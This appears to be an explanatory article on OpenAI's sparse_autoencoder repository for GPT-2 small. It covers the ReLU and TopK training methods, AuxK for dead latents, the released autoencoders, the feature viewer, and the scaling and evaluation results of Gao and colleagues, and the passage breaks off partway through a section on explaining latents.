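# OpenAI's sparse_autoencoder repository: TopK training code, GPT-2 autoencoders and the feature viewer

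## Sparse autoencoders and OpenAI's first release, December 2023

OpenAI's sparse_autoencoder repository is a public collection of code on GitHub for breaking down the internal activity of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, into parts that people can study. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activation vector, the list of numbers at one point inside the model, as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. The current README, OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders*, lists SAEs for GPT-2 small and a visualizer for looking at what they learned. The repository also contains the definition of the autoencoder (model.py), the training code (train.py) and a list of the available weights (paths.py), all under the permissive MIT licence.

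Most of the repository's contents date from June 2024, when OpenAI announced them in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) together with a research paper. OpenAI had opened the repository in December 2023 with a simpler set of autoencoders, built on a method that Anthropic had published two months earlier.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

GPT-2 small splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through 12 layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. Each layer consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately and has 3,072 neurons. An obvious way to learn what the model represents is to collect the texts that activate each neuron.

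This often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a single-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They explain such "polysemantic" neurons by superposition. If a model represents many features, meaning properties of the text such as "this is Arabic script", and each is rare, it can give every feature its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. It can fit in more directions than it has neurons because few features are present at once, so they seldom interfere. Any single neuron then takes part in many unrelated features.

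Superposition is a hypothesis, but the directions that SAEs find do look cleaner than neurons. In the Anthropic model, Arabic script made up 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated one learned direction, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The neuron most correlated with that direction responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues chose this example because a script is easy to test for, so it shows that such directions exist but is weak evidence of how common they are.

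### Encoding and decoding

An SAE looks for these directions using the activations alone. Each unit of its hidden layer, or latent, has an encoder direction for detecting something in the activation vector and a decoder direction for writing it back. Let x be the activation vector, z the vector of latent activations and x̂ the reconstruction. The form that Bricken and colleagues used, in the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, the paper behind OpenAI's June 2024 release, is:

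z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder first subtracts b_pre, a learned baseline, from the activation vector. For each latent, it takes the dot product of the result with that latent's encoder direction and adds the latent's bias from b_enc. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, so a latent with a negative bias stays at zero unless the dot product is large enough to outweigh the bias. The linear decoder multiplies each latent's decoder direction, a column of W_dec, by the latent's activation, sums the results and adds b_pre back.

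A latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions that tilted away from each other, which reduces the chance that one fires when only the other should.

Since there are more latents than dimensions, countless combinations of latents could reproduce the same x, most of them uninformative. Sparsity is what makes the problem tractable, and the training loss asks for it explicitly:

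L = ||x − x̂||² + λ||z||₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a coefficient λ. Researchers want a low L0, which is the number of latents active on a token, but this count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so they penalize the sum instead. Bricken and colleagues also fixed the length of every decoder direction at one. Without a constraint like this, training could make the penalty negligible by making the activations tiny and the decoder directions long.

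*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) reports L0 values between 5 and 70, depending on the layer.

This loss has no term for how well a person can understand the latents. Interpretability is a hoped-for by-product of sparsity. The loss also has no term for the language model's predictions, so Bricken and colleagues could switch off a latent, observe how the predictions changed, and use the result as a separate check on what the latent meant.

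### What the L1 penalty does to activations

The penalty also pushes activations below their ideal values. Suppose a vector x equals 3 times one decoder direction, plus 2 times a second, plus 0.5 times a third, and λ = 1. If the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, the loss splits into a separate term for each latent, (a − z)² + z, where a is the ideal activation and z is the actual one. Each term is smallest at z = a − ½, or at zero if a is ½ or less.

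The ideal activations 3, 2 and 0.5 therefore become 2.5, 1.5 and 0. A perfect reconstruction would have a loss of 5.5, all from the penalty. The shrunken activations have a loss of 4.75, with 0.75 from error and 4 from the penalty, so training moves toward the less accurate reconstruction. The penalty is meant to drop the weakest latent, but it also lowers the other two by 0.5 each, a distortion that grows in proportion to λ.

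Real SAEs have far too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, but shrinkage still occurs. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same constant subtraction and tested for it in SAEs trained on Pythia-70m, a small open model. In five of its six layers, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original vectors. To correct this, they froze the encoder, gave each latent an adjustable scale, and retrained the decoder without the penalty. Reconstruction error fell by about 9%, and the damage to the language model's predictions from using the reconstruction, measured in perplexity, fell by about 24%. Most of the error remained, so shrinkage is only part of why SAEs reconstruct imperfectly. According to the derivation, how often a latent fires should not affect how much correction it needs, but latents that fired more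 often needed more.

### The first set of autoencoders

OpenAI has since rewritten the repository's front page. The original text, *Sparse autoencoder for GPT2 small*, survives in a copy that Johnny Lin, the developer of the website Neuronpedia, made to remove the code's version requirements. It describes 24 SAEs, two for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. One is for the 3,072 neuron activations inside the MLP (mlp_post_act in the code), and the other is for the 768-number vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream (resid_delta_mlp). Each autoencoder has 32,768 latents, about 11 per neuron in the first case and 43 per dimension in the second, for a total of about 786,000 across all 24.

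OpenAI trained the autoencoders on about 64 million tokens with an L1 strength of 0.01. That was a modest amount of data. Bricken and colleagues had used 8 billion activation vectors for a model with only 512 neurons, and they reported that more data made the latents sharper and easier to interpret. The L1 strength is harder to judge because its effect depends on how the loss measures error. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, averaged the squared error over the elements of the vector but summed the penalty. On a vector of 3,072 numbers, averaging the error instead of summing it makes the same L1 strength act 3,072 times as strongly. OpenAI pointed readers to loss.py in the repository for the exact loss.

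A user could download the weights from OpenAI's public storage and run GPT-2 small on a prompt with TransformerLens, a library that exposes a model's internal activations. The user could then pass those activations to the encoder. OpenAI also supplied a data file for each latent, containing the text excerpts that activated that latent most strongly. In the README, OpenAI described the learned dimensions as more interpretable than the MLP's own, but gave no reconstruction error or L0 for these autoencoders.

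### Lin's exploration on Neuronpedia

The first detailed public look at the latents came from outside OpenAI. At the end of January 2024, Lin put 325,000 active latents on Neuronpedia, where visitors could type in a sentence and see which latents it activated (*Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions*, Lin 2024). Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* lists only the MLP-neuron set. If Lin loaded only that set, about 83% of its 393,000 latents were active.

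Lin first searched for the colour red. Typing "red" brought up a latent that fired on those three letters anywhere, including inside "Credentials", and on the colour only about 35% of the time. He then entered "My favorite color is red." and sorted the results by their activation on the last word. The top latent still fired on "rediscovered" and "redraw". The strongest examples for the second latent, in layer 1, all used red as a colour. When he replaced "red" with "crimson" in one of them, the latent still fired, but more weakly. He found no neuron nearly as specific to red; the best candidate responded to colours in general. He could not find a latent for colours in general.

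For a second test he used a sentence about Homer's *Odyssey* and asked how many of the 25 most active latents or neurons "matched". A match meant that the word on which the unit fired most strongly in the sentence was the same as, or close to, the word that dominated its stored examples. Across all layers together, 25 of 25 latents matched and only 4 of 25 neurons. But 22 of those latents came from layer 0, so Lin repeated the count one layer at a time:

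| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents matching, of 25 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 7 |
| Neurons matching, of 25 | 17 | 14 | 14 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 3 |

Over the 12 layers, latents matched 204 times and neurons 132. Lin concluded that latents beat neurons in every layer, but in his figures neurons had one more match than latents in layer 8 and the same number in layer 9. The decline toward the later layers puzzled him, and he asked readers to explain it.

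The test itself may explain some of this, because counting matched words favours latents that track individual words. Those are probably most common in layer 0, where the model has done the least processing of context. Lin's favourite latent, in layer 7, fired on story synopses, a property of a whole passage that a word count captures poorly. The test cannot explain everything, since he also found a layer 11 latent whose strongest examples looked random. The evidence is suggestive at best, as it comes from one person's informal test on a single sentence, with matches judged by eye.

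Lin's complaint about the data files is better supported. OpenAI supplied only the top 20 activations per latent, and often all 20 showed the same word. For one latent in layer 3, all 20 examples showed "love", and GPT-4 used them to explain the latent as being about love. But the latent also activated when Lin changed the word to "hate", and not when he changed it to "like", so he suspected that it represented intense feeling. A list of the strongest activations can hide most of what a latent responds to. Lin proposed grouping and counting similar examples to make room for more varied ones.

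### Two obstacles to larger autoencoders

GPT-2 small was a convenient starting point. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, a March 2024 tool for tracing how a model arrives at an output, also combined SAEs with small models. Larger models presumably represent many more features, so their SAEs would need many more latents. Researchers who tried to build them in early 2024 had two problems with the ReLU recipe.

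One difficulty with the L1 penalty was tuning λ, because researchers cannot directly set L0, the number of active latents. They pick λ, train the autoencoder, count the active latents, and start again if the count is wrong. Values of λ do not carry over easily from one project to another. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a coefficient of 5 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and noted that the number was relevant only with their way of scaling the activations. Comparing designs was also difficult, because an autoencoder with more active latents can reconstruct its input more easily. A fair comparison therefore needs equal L0, which takes more training runs to reach. Raising λ to get sparser latents also shrinks the activations further.

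The other difficulty was dead latents, which have not activated for a long stretch, typically 10 million tokens. If ReLU sets a latent to zero on every input, the latent receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Bricken and colleagues used "resampling" to address this. At four points in training, they took the latents that had been silent for 12,500 steps and reset their weights toward inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. This helped, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

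The share of dead latents grew with the size of the SAE. Templeton and colleagues reported about 2% dead latents in an SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in one with 4 million and 65% in one with 34 million. The largest therefore had only about 12 million live latents. It had about eight times as many latents as the 4 million SAE but little more than four times as many live ones, and the dead ones still took up computation. In OpenAI's own experiments, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. The training code that OpenAI released in June 2024 replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, which fixes the number of active latents in advance, and added AuxK, an extra loss that gives dead latents a training signal.

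## The training code of June 2024, step by step

The repository implements the new method in two files, model.py, which defines the autoencoder, and train.py, which trains it. The code details below come from a public single-GPU adaptation of both files that credits OpenAI's originals. The settings and test results come from Gao and colleagues.

The training script needs a stream of activation vectors, which OpenAI left users to supply. The adaptation has its own data loader. The TransformerLens example in OpenAI's README covers only one short prompt, far less than training requires. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens in most experiments because large batches make it more efficient to spread the work over many GPUs. Earlier projects had tended to use 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. With suitable settings, different batch sizes reached the same final error.

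Before passing each activation vector to the autoencoder, Gao and colleagues also subtracted the average of the vector's entries from each entry and scaled the result to length one, so that every token counted equally in the loss. They believed this mainly gave less weight to the first tokens of each passage.

### One batch, from activation to loss

For each activation vector x, the code computes:

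z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

L = ||x − x̂||²

As before, the encoder computes one number per latent, its pre-activation. TopK then keeps the k largest pre-activations for that token and sets the rest to zero. The decoder is unchanged, and the loss no longer contains a penalty.

A small example has four latents, k = 2, x = (4, 3, 1.5) and b_pre = (1, 1, 1). The encoder works on x − b_pre = (3, 2, 0.5). Each latent has the same direction in the encoder and the decoder.

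| Latent | Direction | Bias | Pre-activation | After TopK and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0 | −1.4 | 0 |

Latents 1 and 2 have the largest pre-activations, so only they stay active. The decoder adds 3 times the first direction and 2 times the second to b_pre, which gives x̂ = (4, 3, 1) and a squared error of 0.25. Unlike the L1 penalty, TopK drops the weak latent without lowering the strong ones.

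ReLU makes a difference only when fewer than k latents have positive pre-activations. With k = 4, it would set latent 4 to zero. Gao and colleagues saw no difference in the training curves with and without ReLU, since the k largest values are almost always positive. Removing the bias b_enc slowed training slightly but left the final error the same.

The TopK idea is about a decade older than its use on language models. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) trained an autoencoder on the image datasets MNIST and NORB, keeping only the k highest activities in its hidden layer. They wanted to test what sparsity achieves by itself, and their representations gave better classification results than several more complicated methods. TopK appealed to OpenAI because researchers could set L0 directly instead of tuning λ.

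The drawback of this control is that every token gets k latents, however simple or complicated its context. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not the best rule and would have preferred to fix only the average number per token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* later did this by applying the limit to a whole batch.

### AuxK and the dead latents

A latent can die in a different way under TopK. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) describes a dead latent in such an autoencoder as one that is almost never among the k largest. Its pre-activation may still be positive, like that of latent 3 in the example, but TopK sets it to zero, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error.

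To find these latents, the code keeps a counter for every latent in the autoencoder. If a latent is among the top k for any token in the batch, with a value above 0.001, its counter resets to zero. Then every counter goes up by one. A latent counts as dead once its counter exceeds a threshold, which the code calculates by dividing 10 million tokens by the number of tokens per batch and rounding down. With 131,072 tokens per batch, the threshold is 76 steps.

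After updating the counters, the code multiplies the pre-activations of all live latents by zero. It picks the k_aux largest values that remain and applies ReLU, so only dead latents with positive pre-activations take part. For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues set k_aux to 512, a power of two near half the vector's 768 dimensions. The decoder combines these latents into a vector ê, and the extra loss compares ê with e, the error that the ordinary reconstruction left behind:

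e = x − x̂

L_aux = ||e − ê||²

L_total = L + α L_aux, with α = 1/32

Suppose latents 3 and 4 in the example are dead and k_aux = 1. The error e is (0, 0, 0.5). Latent 3 has the larger pre-activation, 0.3, so ê = (0, 0, 0.3) and L_aux = 0.2² = 0.04. The gradient raises latent 3's activation on vectors like this one. The increase will not bring latent 3 into the top two here, because its activation would have to exceed 2, but it may do so on another token with a larger third coordinate. The latent then receives gradient from the main loss again.

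The code treats e as a fixed target, so L_aux trains the dead latents and the shared baseline b_pre but not the live latents. It also divides L_aux by the size of the errors, because the errors shrink during training and L_aux would otherwise shrink with them. Gao and colleagues describe dividing per token, while the adaptation divides by the variation across the whole batch. L_aux became undefined on rare occasions in very large runs, so the code replaces undefined values with zero.

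AuxK increases training compute by only about 10% because it reuses the encoder's output, which takes the most computation. It adjusts dead latents a little at every step, which avoids the sudden jumps of resampling. Gao and colleagues modelled it on "ghost grads", an earlier Anthropic technique with a similar purpose.

They tested the remedies on an autoencoder for GPT-2 small with 2 million latents and k = 32. Up to 90% of the latents died with neither AuxK nor "tied" initialization, which starts each latent with matching encoder and decoder directions. With either or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply at first and then generally fell. The early rise is unsurprising for AuxK, because no counter can pass the threshold in the first 76 steps.

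In their largest run, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, 7% of the latents ended up dead. The 90% and 7% figures come from different language models and autoencoder sizes, so the difference does not measure the effect of the remedies. Still, 7% is low for an autoencoder of that size, since Anthropic's share was far higher with only 4 million latents. The remedies mattered less for smaller autoencoders. On GPT-2 small, the ReLU autoencoders that Gao and colleagues trained with resampling for comparison had about as few dead latents as the TopK ones, or fewer.

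### Starting values and updates

The code initializes b_pre to the geometric median of up to 32,768 sample activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Outliers shift it less than they shift the mean.

Each latent starts with a random direction, which the code copies from the encoder to the decoder. A new latent therefore outputs the same direction that it detects, so its output is likely to be useful from the start. Training can then change the two copies independently. In a test with about 131,000 latents, this tied start substantially reduced the reconstruction error, separately from its effect on dead latents. Gao and colleagues also scaled the encoder so that the first reconstructions had the same length as the inputs. This made no difference with a tied start and was slightly harmful without one.

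During training, the code keeps every decoder column at length one. TopK has no sparsity penalty that longer columns could help reduce, but Gao and colleagues kept this constraint because it slightly lowered the error. The code also removes the part of each column's gradient that runs parallel to the column. That part could only change the column's length, which normalization would undo, but the Adam optimizer would still include it in the running averages it uses for later updates.

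Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the sum of a running estimate of the gradient's size and a small constant ε, which prevents division by zero. Since the code averages gradients over a large batch, they can be so small that ε outweighs them, and the size of an update then depends on the scale of the loss. Gao and colleagues avoided this by setting ε to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, and lower for some of the largest runs. They otherwise used ordinary settings (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999) and a constant learning rate. The GPT-4 autoencoders needed a cap on gradient size to remain stable at higher learning rates.

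Finally, they kept a running average of the weights, with the newest weights contributing 0.1% at each step. This averaging allowed slightly higher learning rates and added little overhead.

### Sharding and sparse kernels

An SAE can be much larger than the model it describes. With 2 million latents and 768 dimensions, the encoder and decoder together have more than 3 billion weights, about 25 times as many as GPT-2 small. The largest SAEs do not fit on one GPU.

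Gao and colleagues divided the latents among the GPUs, because an SAE has only an encoder and a decoder, too few layers for the common approach of placing different layers on different GPUs. For the 16-million-latent autoencoder they used 512 shards, with roughly 32,000 latents in each. Finding the k largest latents overall requires comparing values across shards, so the shards exchange their largest candidates before the decoder runs. To limit the traffic, each shard sends at most about twice its even share. If too many of the largest latents are in one shard, some are dropped, so the selection can differ slightly from an exact TopK.

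The other saving comes from skipping zeros. With 131,072 latents and k = 32, only one latent in 4,096 is active on a given token, yet ordinary matrix multiplication would process all of them. OpenAI wrote GPU routines, or kernels, that process only the active latents. One kernel multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse matrix, and another computes the product of two dense matrices only at chosen positions.

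In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) divide a training step into six computations: the forward passes of the encoder and the decoder, and the gradients for the encoder, the decoder, the latents and b_pre. OpenAI's code greatly reduces the compute needed for all of these except the encoder's forward pass, which has to compute every pre-activation to find the largest ones. If the six take about the same amount of compute, reducing five of them to almost nothing leaves one sixth of the total. Gao and colleagues give this sixfold reduction as the theoretical limit. They report that at the largest scales, a naive implementation can be ten times slower than their optimized one.

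In practice, the encoder's forward pass took up much of the remaining computation, and the pre-activations took up much of the memory. A batch of 131,072 tokens and an SAE with 131,072 latents produce about 17 billion pre-activations per step. Gao and colleagues suggested dividing the latents into groups and sending each token to only some of them. Mudide and colleagues built an SAE of this kind, the Switch SAE, which runs only one group's encoder for each token.

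### TopK against other activation functions

By mid-2024 researchers had proposed other ways to avoid the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. A Gated SAE determines which latents are active separately from how active they are. ProLU sets a latent to zero below a learned threshold and leaves its value unchanged above it. The threshold has no usable gradient, so training ProLU requires an approximate one, and Gao and colleagues tried two approximations.

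They trained ReLU, Gated, ProLU and TopK autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. For each of the alternatives to TopK, they tried several learning rates and penalty strengths, with six to eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens and four rounds of resampling. The main measure was normalized MSE, the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation.

At 32,768 latents, TopK had lower error than ReLU and ProLU for a given L0, but was only comparable to Gated. Its advantage over ReLU grew with the number of latents. TopK also did better on downstream loss, the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. With 131,072 latents, it had the best trade-off between downstream loss and L0 of any method. At L0 = 128, TopK had lower downstream loss even when reconstruction error was the same. Gao and colleagues found the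 same pattern on GPT-4 but were less confident in those runs.

The evidence against ReLU is therefore strong, and the evidence against Gated comes mainly from downstream loss. The ProLU comparison is less complete than the others because one of the two ProLU versions never reached an L0 of 25, even with a weak penalty.

Working outside OpenAI, Mudide and colleagues trained TopK, Gated, ReLU and Switch SAEs with 24,576 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 small, using about 820 million tokens. TopK consistently reconstructed better than the Switch SAEs, which mostly did better than Gated and ReLU. This suggests that TopK has a clearer reconstruction advantage over Gated than OpenAI found. Mudide and colleagues did not use AuxK or resampling, so TopK's lead in their experiment cannot have come from AuxK.

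Gao and colleagues also tested whether shrinkage explains the gap between TopK and ReLU. They ran a trained encoder to find which latents were active, then froze that selection and the decoder. They then adjusted only the values of the active latents, keeping them positive, to minimize the error.

In ReLU autoencoders, the best values were higher on average than the encoder's own, as expected from shrinkage. In TopK autoencoders, the adjustments were smaller and had no consistent direction. Correcting the values noticeably improved both kinds, so the TopK encoder does not find the best values either. But the correction closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. The rest must come from the choice of latents or the decoder's learned directions, and the test cannot separate these.

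### Overfitting to k

Since k is just a number in the code, a user could train an autoencoder with one value and run it with another. This would be convenient because nobody knows which k gives the most interpretable latents. Gao and colleagues examined changing k after training in the June 2024 version of their paper, but left the analysis out of the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025.

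When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, the reconstruction error fell a little at first and then became substantially worse. Downstream loss worsened less. They interpret this as overfitting to the training value of k. In a reply on the Alignment Forum, they note that the value ranked k + 1 is almost always substantially positive. The decoder never learns to use that latent together with the k above it, so including it later can add something the reconstruction does not need.

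Their remedy, Multi-TopK, computes the main loss for two values of k and adds the results:

L(k) + L(4k)/8

For k = 32, the code would reconstruct each vector once from its 32 largest latents and once from its 128 largest, and weight the second error by one eighth. This was enough for the error to keep falling as users included more latents, at every value of k that Gao and colleagues tried.

Multi-TopK also lets a fixed threshold replace the fixed number of latents after training, so the number of active latents can vary by token. With ordinary TopK, a threshold works as well as a fixed number only when the average L0 stays below the training value, whereas the two rules give nearly the same error throughout with Multi-TopK.

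Multi-TopK is more flexible than ordinary TopK but does slightly worse at k itself. In the same forum reply, Gao and colleagues recommend training a separate autoencoder for each k. The adapted training script includes only the ordinary TopK loss and AuxK, so a user who wants Multi-TopK has to add it.

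## The GPT-2 autoencoders and the feature viewer released in June 2024

Alongside the training code, OpenAI released 96 new autoencoders for GPT-2 small, labelled v5 (version 5) in the code. They cover four locations in each of the model's 12 layers, and each location has one autoencoder with 32,768 latents ("32k" in the file names) and one with 131,072 ("128k"). All use TopK with k = 32. Together they have about 7.9 million latents, ten times as many as the first release.

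Each layer of GPT-2 small adds to the residual stream twice, first from attention and then from the MLP. The four locations are these two additions and the residual stream after each.

| Name in the code | What the autoencoder reads | Name in TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|
| resid_delta_attn | The vector that attention adds | hook_attn_out |
| resid_post_attn | The residual stream after attention | hook_resid_mid |
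| resid_delta_mlp | The vector that the MLP adds | hook_mlp_out |
| resid_post_mlp | The residual stream after the MLP, at the end of the layer | hook_resid_post |

All four are vectors of 768 numbers. The README's loading example also lists mlp_post_act, a location from the first release, but version 5 has no autoencoders for that location.

An autoencoder with 32,768 latents has one encoder direction and one decoder direction per latent, each with 768 numbers. That makes 2 × 768 × 32,768, or about 50 million, weights, which take up 201 MB at 4 bytes each. The layer 1 weight file in Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small__res_mlp_32k-oai*, a converted copy of one of the sets, is also 201 MB. The larger autoencoders take up about 805 MB each. All 96 autoencoders together take up roughly 48 GB and have about 12 billion weights, nearly 100 times as many as GPT-2 small.

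### Loading an autoencoder

The README's example runs the prompt "This is an example of a prompt that" through GPT-2 small and passes some of the resulting activations through an autoencoder. It loads the model with TransformerLens and turns off an adjustment the library normally makes to the model's weights, so that the activations match those of the original GPT-2. After storing the activations from every layer, it selects the location resid_post_mlp in layer 6 (the seventh layer, since numbering starts at 0) and downloads the matching 32k autoencoder from OpenAI's public storage. To use a different autoencoder, a user changes the layer number, the location or the name of the function that supplies the file path.

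One easily misread line copies the activations, unchanged, into a variable whose name ends in "ln", short for layer normalization. The encode function does the normalization itself. It returns the latent activations and a record called info, which holds each vector's average and scale so that the decode function can return the reconstruction to the original scale. GPT-2's layers normalize the residual stream in much the same way before processing it, so Gao and colleagues trained the autoencoders on vectors in the form that the model uses.

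Finally, the example prints a normalized error for each token, which is the squared error divided by the squared length of the original activation. In the paper, the divisor is the error of always predicting the mean activation, usually a smaller number. The same reconstruction therefore tends to have a lower error by the README's measure than by the paper's, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

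### The viewer

OpenAI also published a web viewer for latents from the GPT-2 small autoencoders and from its 16-million-latent GPT-4 autoencoder. Each latent's page shows text excerpts that activate it. Gao and colleagues also refer readers to the viewer for examples of how removing a latent affects the model's predictions.

OpenAI highlighted a GPT-4 latent for the idea that people and things are flawed. It activates on a passage telling toddlers that everyone has both terrible and wonderful days, on a programmer's comment that every software system "has warts", and on a religious text about an imperfect Earth. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts* lists others for price increases, machine learning training logs and algebraic rings. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 latents tended to be more complex than GPT-2's, and some responded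 to the same concept in several languages.

Visitors could learn little about the typical latent from hand-picked examples, but the viewer also had a button that opened a random one. On the day of the release, the software developer Simon Willison came across latent 5140, which seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions and passing information to the Admiralty. A visitor cannot tell from a list of excerpts whether these share a theme, such as reporting to an authority, or are unrelated.

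Willison also copied the viewer's notice of two restrictions. Only 65,536 of the GPT-4 latents, about 0.4% of the total, were available. The excerpts came from The Pile, a public text collection, with some copyrighted parts left out, rather than from OpenAI's internal training data.

OpenAI released neither the GPT-4 autoencoder's weights nor the GPT-4 activations used to train it, so outsiders could read about a GPT-4 latent but could not experiment with it. Someone who suspected that the "flawed" latent really tracked reassurance could not test whether new sentences activated it, as Lin had done with "love" and "hate" on GPT-2. They also could not switch the latent off, measure the reconstruction error or check the share of dead latents. They could do all of this for GPT-2 small, because the language model and the autoencoders are public.

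In June 2026 OpenAI still described the viewer in the README as publicly hosted, and its announcement still linked to it, though neither confirms that every latent's page still loads. The viewer's code makes up a large part of the repository, which has 1,480 lines of Python and 795 lines in the files that build the viewer's interface, according to an automated count, *openai / sparse_autoencoder*.

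### How error falls with more latents

The larger autoencoders cost four times as much to store, so a user might ask how much accuracy the extra latents buy. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to a series of GPT-4 autoencoders that they had trained until the error stopped improving. It predicts normalized MSE from the number of latents n and the number of active latents k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

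The constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085, and the logarithms are natural. For k = 32, the formula simplifies to:

L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.199

Going from 32,768 to 131,072 latents lowers the first term from 0.276 to 0.220. The second term does not depend on n, so normalized MSE falls from about 0.47 to about 0.42. Halving the first term would take about 71 times as many latents, and even an unlimited number would leave an error of about 0.20. Raising k to 128 with 32,768 latents lowers the error further, to about 0.39, but gives a person four times as many active latents to interpret for each token.

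The fit is for GPT-4, so these numbers are not the errors of the released GPT-2 autoencoders. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error, so the GPT-2 errors are presumably lower. The formula also applies only when k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions in the activation vector.

The constant term surprised OpenAI's researchers, because a large enough autoencoder can in principle reconstruct anything. They tentatively suggest that some of what the activations contain has little structure to learn. In support, they trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional random noise and found that the error fell only as n^(−0.04), compared with roughly n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small.

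Autoencoders with more latents also take longer to train. The number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.6 on GPT-2 small and n^0.65 on GPT-4, where n is the number of latents, so quadrupling the latents required between 2 and 2.5 times as many tokens. Gao and colleagues trained the 16-million-latent autoencoder on 40 billion tokens but did not have enough compute to train it to convergence.

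An autoencoder can have a low reconstruction error without being useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents and k = 1 could assign a separate latent to every possible activation vector, which would make reconstruction perfect but explain nothing. They therefore added four tests of quality.

### Effect on the model's predictions

The first test measures downstream loss with the reconstruction in place of the real activation, to check whether the reconstruction keeps the information the model uses.

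Earlier researchers had usually compared the result with the loss after setting the activation to zero. By this measure, the 16-million-latent autoencoder recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. This figure overstates the autoencoder's quality because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model. If the normal loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12, an autoencoder that raises the loss to 2.18 recovers 98.2% of the difference, but an increase of 0.18 can be large for a language model.

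Gao and colleagues preferred to report how much compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss. For GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place, this was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in loss can cancel out most of the benefit of a very large training run. The compute figure is more informative about what the autoencoder loses. It also comes from replacing the activations at only one layer, five sixths of the way through the model.

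### Probes for known features

A good autoencoder should have latents for features that people already expect a language model to represent. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 tasks with yes-or-no answers to test for such latents. The tasks included identifying the language of a text, the topic of a news article, the sentiment of an Amazon review and whether a person is a politician.

For each task, they fitted a simple classifier, or probe, to one latent at a time. The probe estimates the probability of "yes" as σ(w z + b), where z is the latent's value before TopK, w and b are fitted numbers, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. They recorded the lowest loss from any single latent on each task and averaged these losses over tasks. If a single latent separates French text from everything else, the loss on that task is close to zero.

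On GPT-2 small, autoencoders with more latents generally did better, and TopK mostly beat ReLU. Both did much better than probes on the 768 individual dimensions of the residual stream. On GPT-4, the probe score improved during training even though the autoencoder was never trained on the tasks. In the largest autoencoder, the relevant latents began to develop after about 10 billion tokens.

Part of the advantage may come from having more candidates, since the best match is chosen from 131,072 latents rather than 768 dimensions. Gao and colleagues also call the test noisy, and it depends on people's assumptions about which features a model should have, so a latent that captures something nobody thought to test doesn't improve the score.

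### Explaining latents with short patterns

The third test measures whether a simple explanation can predict when a latent fires. An explanation has low recall if it misses cases in which the latent fires, and low precision if it covers cases in which the latent doesn't fire. Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every instance of "stop" has perfect recall on these phrases but poor precision, and an earlier OpenAI method for scoring explanations still rated it highly.

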